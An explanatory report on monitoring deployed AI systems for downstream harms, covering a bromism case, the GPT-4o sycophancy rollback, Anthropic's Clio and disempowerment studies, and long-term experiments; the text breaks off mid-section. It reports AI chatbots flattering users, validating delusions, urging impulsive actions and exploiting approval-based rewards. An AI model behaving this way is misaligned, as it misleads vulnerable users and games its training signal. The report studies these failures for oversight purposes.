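# Detecting harms from deployed AI systems that appear only downstream, and where to place the monitoring

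## Why some harms cannot be seen where the output is produced

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring its behavior and the effects of its use after release. The obvious place to measure is the point of production, where the system generates its output and the developer or host keeps logs and other measurements. These logs can show a failed request, a slow reply or a forbidden phrase, but they contain much less evidence of downstream harm, which occurs or becomes visible only after an output has reached a user, another process or a third party.

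*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt, decided to eliminate chloride from his diet and consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. For three months he replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide bought online. He developed bromism, a toxic syndrome that can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, against a normal maximum of 7.3 mg/L.

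The doctors never obtained the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the reply listed bromide and included a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Such a reply is ordinary in a discussion of chemistry or cleaning products, and whether it did harm depended on what the reader then put in his food. A reviewer who found it in a log would therefore have had little reason to investigate.

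### Who can see what along the chain

Several organisations usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person its output affects. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, maps the information each of them holds. With software that screens job applications, for example, a developer trains a language model, a host runs it on servers and sells access, and an application provider builds a recruitment product on top. An employer uses the product to sort CVs. An applicant receives a rejection, and a court or regulator may eventually receive a complaint.

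| Actor | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, and usage if it also hosts the model | Use of copies that others host; later outcomes |
| Host | Volume, timing and content of requests, within its privacy commitments | What the customer did with the reply |
| Application provider | Users' interactions, feedback and complaints | Decisions outside the application; effects on people who are not users |
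| Using organisation | The decision it took and sometimes the outcome | The model's inner workings; the same fault at other organisations |
| Affected person | The loss or injury itself | Often, that an AI system played any part; other people's outcomes |
| Public institution, such as a hospital or court | Diagnoses, rulings and complaints from many people | The original output; the number of people exposed to it |

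One company can occupy several of these positions. OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, for other firms to build on. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives these examples and adds that commercial relationships restrict the flow of information, because customers expect confidentiality from their vendors. Usage is even harder to monitor for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A cloud company that hosts such a model still processes the usage data, but a person who runs it on private hardware leaves no central record.

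The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, found much the same division of knowledge. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) says that model providers may lack data on deployment, while application developers generate this data but may be unable to share it because of privacy and competition concerns. Researchers and policymakers need all of this information but may not have access to any of it.

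Fragmentation only partly explains why some harms cannot be seen where the output is produced. In the bromism case, a single company was developer, host and application provider, so it could have stored the entire conversation, but the blood test was done in a hospital laboratory. That laboratory was the sensor, which here means anything that records evidence of harm and could pass it on, such as a server log, a camera, a complaint desk or a survey.

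### Later, to someone else, or only in the aggregate

The simplest reason a harm may not be visible where the output is produced is that it has not happened yet. Developers can instead measure a proxy that is available earlier than the outcome that matters, such as how often users click a thumbs-up button. But a proxy can mislead. The man who ate bromide followed his plan for three months, and nothing in the case report suggests that he was dissatisfied with the answer he had received.

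A system may also harm people who never use it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. In one case, Starbucks used an algorithm to allocate shifts according to predicted customer traffic. This served the company's aim of saving costs, but workers' schedules changed constantly at short notice and they could not predict their income. In Arkansas, an algorithm set the hours of home care for disabled people under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

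Other harms exist only in the aggregate, so no single output looks wrong. Hoffmann describes voice recognition software that the testing organisation ETS used to catch people sitting English exams on behalf of UK visa applicants. Over three years it flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. A reviewer with one recording could easily have believed the software, but the proportion of tests it flagged should have raised doubts.

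ETS could in principle have detected its failure where the output was produced, since it had both numbers. That was not possible with ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, which the Chicago police introduced in 2016. A 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the level before deployment. As a result, officers arrived later at ordinary emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. Each dispatch may have been a reasonable response to an alert, but the harm appeared in the average response to other people's calls, which ShotSpotter's alert logs don't contain.

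### The parts of detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the start of a harm and action on it. It includes the time until a sensor records the harm, the time from then until somebody recognises it, and the time from then until somebody acts.

In the bromism case, the harm began sometime in the three months before admission. The hospital's first blood test detected the bromide, but the standard assay measures bromide as chloride, so the laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, well above the normal maximum of 108. The doctors and the Poison Control service recognized the bromism during the admission by ruling out other explanations for the odd blood chemistry. They treated the patient, and he recovered.

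That chronology covers the patient's treatment, but the timeline for responding to the chatbot was different. The doctors learned of ChatGPT's part only once the man was well enough to explain his diet, and their report came out in August 2025. When Live Science then asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to service terms that say the product is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Neither the doctors' report nor the Live Science article describes a change to the system.

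It is also hard to establish that a particular AI system caused or contributed to a particular harm, a problem called attribution. In this case, the evidence is the patient's own account and the doctors' later experiment. The doctors inferred from the timeline that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they did not know which, and replies vary with the earlier turns of a conversation. This evidence makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed to the harm, but it does not establish what the chatbot told him.

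It matters to separate the parts because they call for different remedies. A new sensor would have done little for the Arkansas beneficiaries, whose complaints were already on record. They needed somebody with access to the software to treat those complaints as evidence of a fault. Each harm case below therefore gives, where the evidence permits, the dates when the harm began, was first recorded, was recognised and was acted on.

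### Rare harms and the missing denominator

Even a harm that a reader could spot in an output may be too rare for testing to find. Suppose, for illustration, that it arises in one conversation per million and that a developer tests 10,000 conversations before release. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one case in the test is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. After release, 100 million conversations would produce about 100 cases. If the people affected report 2% of them, the expected number of reports is two, and the usual model for rare independent events gives a chance of about 14% (e^−2) that no report arrives.

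If an event never occurs in n independent test trials, the developer can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

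For 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is therefore 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. The test is compatible with a harm 300 times as frequent as the one in the example, or 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations. To lower the bound to one per million, the developer would need three million clean conversations. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use and that testers recognise a harmful conversation when they read one. The second assumption fails for many downstream harms, so a test set could contain the bromide reply several times and still count as clean.

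Two reports are also hard to interpret without a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Dividing them by 100 million conversations gives a rate of one in 50 million, but the true rate was fifty times higher because 98% of cases went unreported. The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. If all 100 cases came from 10,000 conversations about replacing table salt, the risk was 1% in those conversations but one in a million across the whole service.

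Collections of incidents are especially prone to this weakness. The AI Incident Database had gathered more than 1,200 incidents by the time Hoffmann wrote, 279 of them since the start of 2025. She cautions that it relies on journalism and so over-represents incidents that attract attention, and that harms without a discrete event, such as damage to education from overreliance on AI, barely appear. In a random sample of 200 incidents, she linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI system. That figure can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail, because nobody has counted the times they worked.

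Passive surveillance relies on people to report harms. Active surveillance means checking a defined population at set intervals, whether or not anyone reports a harm. It costs more, but it provides a denominator for calculating harm rates from the start. A cheaper compromise is to monitor a sentinel, a site or group where harm is likely to appear early or where somebody will record it well. For example, a poison control centre could be a sentinel for dangerous dietary advice. Vaccine researchers have also developed statistical tests for deciding when accumulating reports exceed the number expected by chance.

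### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent survey of these difficulties. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is numbered NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Its appendix counts 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium at the workshops, which adds up to 216, but also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks into themes, working from notes rather than recordings.

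The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs. Security monitoring checks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks for departures from laws and standards. Large-scale impacts monitoring checks for system properties with wide downstream effects.

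The findings on visibility match the chain described above. Developers do not know how their models are used unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it, and an organisation may not even know which AI services its own staff use on personal accounts. Workshop participants said they could not see what third-party applications do with their data. One observed that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Rao and colleagues also note that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, are expensive or never become available. They ask how an incident report could capture a large-scale harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

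This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the sources are not fully independent. The literature search started from five papers, including the two by Stein and his co-authors and the one by Pratt and Tanjaya, and Merlin Stein was an external reviewer of the NIST draft. The workshops add a good deal of independent testimony about obstacles, but nobody measured how many harms the existing arrangements miss.

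The more consequential limitation is scope. To keep the work tractable, Rao and colleagues considered only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, leaving out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. This is defensible for a standards body, since a developer can act on what it measures in its own system. But it fits poorly with the sixth category, which concerns wide downstream impacts yet looks for them in properties of the system. The emergency response times that exposed the problem in Chicago measure how well a city's police respond, so they would seem to fall outside the scope.

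### Linking usage to outcomes

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect and connect three kinds of information: how firms integrate models into products and in which sectors, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider impacts follow. They also want each finding tied to a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a correction to a deployed model. In the arithmetic above, usage data supply the denominator and incident data the numerator, and different organisations currently hold the two.

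They suggest that hosts could report the volume of model use by industry and region, and that application providers could report what requests are for, such as CV screening, therapy or medical advice. Governments could begin cheaply by watching public channels for evidence of harm, and later create an ombudsman for complaints or require major incidents to be reported. As precedents, Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level monitoring of drugs with the observations of individual doctors. The European Union's AI Act already requires some post-market monitoring, in which providers must collect and review evidence on a product after its release.

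Stein and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Chat logs contain personal data, and if only consenting users share them, the sample is biased. Voluntary cooperation favours the companies most willing to be examined. A company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures. Usage by sector can be commercially sensitive, and monitoring that industry pays for can be of low quality. They claim only that the precedents from other industries have been at least partly effective. Accident investigation, for example, sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries.

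Combined data may also fail to support the causal inferences that Stein and colleagues suggest it would allow, such as those drawn from comparing economic outcomes with regional AI use. Regions that adopt AI early differ from others in wealth, industry and education, and any of these could explain a difference in outcomes. A company can attribute later differences to a change in its system by keeping a holdback group of users on the old version or without the system, but aggregated national statistics contain no such group.

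The bromism case suggests how fine-grained the links would have to be. A monthly count of medical conversations would not have revealed the problem. Somebody would have had to search the conversations for one chemical substitution. The host could do this on its own servers, while a government would need access to the logs, but the host would have had no reason to search for bromide until a hospital told it to.

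## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what a developer sees in its own conversations

A company that both develops and hosts a chatbot can see more than anyone else in the chain, because it holds the conversations, the users' ratings and a record of who comes back. OpenAI had all of these in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of candour. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the checks it ran before release and why they failed.

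### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the company's account, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users soon posted examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes one in which the model praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

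OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback finished about five days after it began.

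That detection delay is short, but it covers only the worst version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March. That version, known inside the company as GG, had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose, but it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

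### What each check measured

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test the model's maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations that informed the launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, discourages it. Evaluations can detect sycophancy, and Anthropic, the developer of the rival chatbot Claude, had built one for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A reply that congratulates somebody on a delusion is alarming to any reader who knows what to look for, unlike the bromide reply, which looked harmless on the page.

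Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. They largely did not cover cases where the model flatters a well-meaning user into a bad decision.

In the A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Users liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily. The experiment was sound because the users on the old version served as a holdback group, so OpenAI could attribute the difference to the update. But the test measured approval and return visits, and flattery can raise both.

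Only the expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, picked up the problem. Accounts differ on how clearly they did so. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, part of the company had recognised the harm before release, and the company failed to act on it.

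OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the choice was natural for a research organisation, because researchers tend to trust measurements over an unease they cannot quantify, and he estimates that a release involves something like hundreds of measurements. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. However, Georgetown Law found that by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

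### How approval can rise while users are worse served

OpenAI also used user ratings to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

As a simplification, let the total reward for an answer be a·q + b·u, where q is its quality according to the main reward signal, u is its approval from users, and a and b are weights. Suppose a flattering answer scores d lower in quality than a candid one but e higher in approval. Training favours the flattering answer whenever b·e > a·d, so raising b relative to a makes it favour flattery in more cases.

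OpenAI's early diagnosis is consistent with this account. The company believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs-up clicks, and that this model was too easy to exploit.

The same decision weakened the A/B test as evidence. Once a developer trains a model to earn thumbs-up clicks, a higher thumbs-up rate mainly shows that the training worked.

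The average can also conceal who is approving. Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer. For 950 of them the task is routine, and flattery raises approval from 80% to 82%. The other 50 ask about a delusional belief or about stopping a medicine, and flattery raises their approval from 70% to 90% while making the advice worse. Overall approval rises from 79.5% to 82.4%, partly because the 50 people who got worse advice approved of it more often. Splitting the results by topic would not reveal the problem, since approval rose in both groups.

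Ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share fell below the baseline where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. People seem to rate a harmful conversation lower once they have recognised the harm, so ratings are a late signal. The comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

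This may also explain why the April episode ended so quickly. The loudest complaints came from people who could tell that ChatGPT was flattering them, since users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain.

### Warnings that did not lead to action in time

In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders had received a wave of emails from some of those users, who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman passed the messages to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Passive surveillance had produced reports, but they read as praise for the product.

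OpenAI could have searched its logs to find out how common such conversations were, but at the time its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that something serious was happening to some users, but without a denominator we can't calculate a rate from them, and they don't show which crises the chatbot caused and which only happened while someone was using it.

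*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a more specific warning. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the case is about earlier versions of ChatGPT. His parents sued in August. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but the conversations continued. These figures come from the summary in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* by Orlins, a public defender who sides with the family. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT detected the danger many times and nobody acted on it.

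OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the complaint, filed in November 2025, the company attributes the harm to misuse and cites terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also says that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. According to Orlins, the company argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing." The chat logs that OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders cannot check the flags against the messages. Neither Thubron nor Orlins reports a ruling on them, and the November answer is the latest step in the case either describes.

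On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI making similar claims. In one, the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy allege that the company had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations and failed to intervene, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

### Searching conversations without a list of known harms

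A flag for self-harm works because somebody decided in advance to look for self-harm. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had specified. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring summaries.
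3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of analysis, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

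Analyzing many conversations together can reveal misuse that is invisible in a single conversation. Anthropic's Clio system found a large group of requests, spread over many accounts, for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators established that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and the company removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. These are good results for sorting, but they do not measure the share of harmful conversations that Clio would bring to an analyst's attention.

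For rare harms that share is likely to be small. In the earlier illustration of 100 harmful cases in 100 million conversations, a sample of one million would contain one case on average, and Clio would either drop it or absorb it into a large group about something like diet. To expect 50 cases, Anthropic would have to process 50 million conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so this would cost about $24,400, which a large developer can easily afford. But the algorithm would still have to put those 50 conversations in a group of their own. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

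### How often the signs appear

A developer that knows what it is looking for can classify a sample of conversations and estimate how often it occurs. OpenAI did this after releasing GPT-5 and published the results in October 2025. Anthropic's study of disempowerment followed in January 2026. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate or their judgements and actions do not reflect their own values.

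| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Users with potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
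| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

OpenAI's first figure corresponds to 560,000 people among 800 million weekly users. Its safety team worked from a statistical sample of conversations, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries give neither the sample size nor an error rate, which matters a great deal at such low frequencies. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one healthy user in a thousand would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the entire estimate. Some mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may instead be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. However, that range describes how many people might be susceptible, not how many had a crisis. OpenAI's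 estimate also dates from after the change of model, so it cannot show how common these signs were in April.

Anthropic has published much more about its method. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of distortion and on related factors such as the user's vulnerability. It also checked conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion for signs that the distortion had occurred. The researchers then used Clio's methods to group and describe the results.

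The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and wellness. In software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to somebody who asks for advice about a partner.

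The researchers compared the ratings with human labels. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this standard is forgiving because a moderate conversation rated as severe still counts as agreement. The rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 severe conversations, and the researchers analysed 7,200 that were moderate or severe. If the model had rated 600 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe total would be wrong, but the agreement figure would not change. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. Another limitation is that Claude models rated conversations with Claude and may share its blind spots.

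The two companies' rates are not comparable, because one is a share of users and the other a share of conversations. If each user had ten independent conversations a week and 0.076% of conversations were severe, about 0.76% of users would have at least one severe conversation a week. But severe conversations are probably concentrated among fewer people, which would lower that figure.

Even with a good estimate, the developer still has to decide what to do about the individual people it counts. Spending ten minutes on each of 560,000 people would take reviewers about 93,000 hours, or a week's work for some 2,300 full-time staff. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to self-harm.

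### What the person did afterwards

A classifier has only the text of the conversation, so it can't detect whether the person then stopped taking a medicine, sent the message or ignored the advice. For this reason Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. Some conversations with severe potential will have done no damage, because the user was sceptical or lost interest.

The researchers regard their counts of harm that had actually occurred, by contrast, as a probable lower bound, because these counts depend on users returning to the same conversation and mentioning what happened. They found groups of users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said they regretted it. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs said they still held them, and some had already ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Such a count would also have missed the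 man with bromism, unless he had gone back to the chatbot and described his symptoms.

The researchers also studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person was getting worse from one week to the next. They recommend interviews, analysis of several conversations by the same user, and randomised trials, which can measure changes that people never mention to a chatbot.

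### Privacy and detail

Following users across conversations would mean keeping more of what they write and linking it to them. People confide illnesses, business plans and family conflicts to chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find even Clio invasive, that such a tool could threaten civil liberties in the wrong hands, and that statistics about a small community can expose it without naming anyone.

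They reply that analysts can learn from patterns without reading the conversations. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the groups that reached the analysts contained private information, but this result doesn't guarantee privacy. Because Clio's output is free text, its developers had difficulty applying formal protections such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a result.

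Aggregation can show that many people are asking about a subject, but it cannot identify a particular teenager who needs urgent help. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check that it applies in research on general usage, and it lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

Privacy limits restricted the data available to the disempowerment study. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem was growing, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company stores for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers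 could not tell whether the models explained the rise, whether different kinds of people had begun leaving ratings, or whether users had become more willing to disclose their troubles.

A longer record of ordinary conversations would have removed the doubt about who leaves ratings. Instead of keeping that record, a developer could classify conversations as they arrive, keep the monthly counts and delete the text. The counts would show trends in harms the developer already knew about, but when a hospital reported a new kind of harm, the developer would have no old conversations to search.

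## Effects that take weeks to appear: long trials of search advertising and chatbots

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o relied on a poor measure, but even a good measure can give the wrong answer if the test ends before users have adjusted to the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that tests typically last three days to three months, although platforms usually judge their business by the quarter or the year.

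A short test of a search engine can mislead. If the results get worse, people have to search again, so the number of queries rises, but later some of them give up on the service. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, describes this pattern. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

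The effect of a change after t weeks can be written as a + l(t), where a is the immediate effect and l(t) is the effect of new behavior users have learned through exposure to the change. A one-week test measures little more than a, so it gets the sign of the long-term effect wrong if l(t) has the opposite sign and eventually exceeds a in magnitude.

### How Google measured what users had learned

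Google's search advertising team studied ad blindness, in which people who have seen poor ads become less likely to click on any ad. Good ads have the opposite effect, which the team called sightedness. Suppose showing more ads raises clicks by 4% at once, but over several months makes users 6% less likely to click. A one-week test would show a gain, even though clicks would eventually fall to 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978 of their original level, a loss of about 2%.

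Running the same test for longer does not solve the problem by itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect also shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even small shifts can hide the learned change. They found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment:

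1. In a pre-period, both groups get the existing system, A. This checks that the groups are alike.
2. One group then gets the new version, B, usually for about three months, while the other stays on A. Google assigns cookies, the files that identify a browser, and each cookie stays in its group throughout.
3. In a post-period, both groups get A again. The immediate effect is now zero, so any remaining difference comes from what users learned while they were treated differently.

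But the post-period gives no result until the treatment ends. To track the change as it happened, the team added another group that also got B, but drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise saw A. Both groups used the same system on any given day, but only the long-exposed group had a history with it, so a difference in clicking between them measured learning up to that day.

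The team plotted ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve l(t) = L(1 − e^(−rt)) fitted reasonably well, where L is the final learned change and r, the same for all ten changes, is the speed of learning. L depended on the quality of the ads people had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, measures quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to.

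The learned effects were strong on smartphones. Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. It had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click an ad.

The design is convincing, although this is a company's account of its own success. The obvious objection is that users whose cookies survive for months are unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicts the effect so reliably, and that larger changes produced larger effects. They also acknowledge that an experiment that randomises users cannot capture the effect on advertisers or publishers, who deal with both the treatment and control groups. Similarly, a chatbot experiment that randomises users would miss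 harm to their families or colleagues unless somebody measured those people too.

### How often short tests mislead

Reversals like this seem to be uncommon. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not consider them a prevalent concern, and thought the public literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But large platforms each run at least 10,000 tests a year, so if the Netflix rate applied to them, each would make at least 500 decisions a year that a two-month test would change.

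Two months may also be too short. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the checks that limit clickbait and other low-quality material. After one month these users were more active by most measures and had seen about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change.

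The experts identified changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Making a chatbot more flattering is more like those changes than like adding a new button, so the reassuring average may not apply to it. Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist in chatbots.

A more basic problem with borrowing this evidence is that the late outcome in nearly all these tests is whether people stay, watch or spend. A chatbot that made its users dependent on it could pass a retention test of any length. Google could find ad blindness in its own logs because it cared about clicks, but a developer that wants to know whether its users have become lonelier generally has to ask them.

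### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

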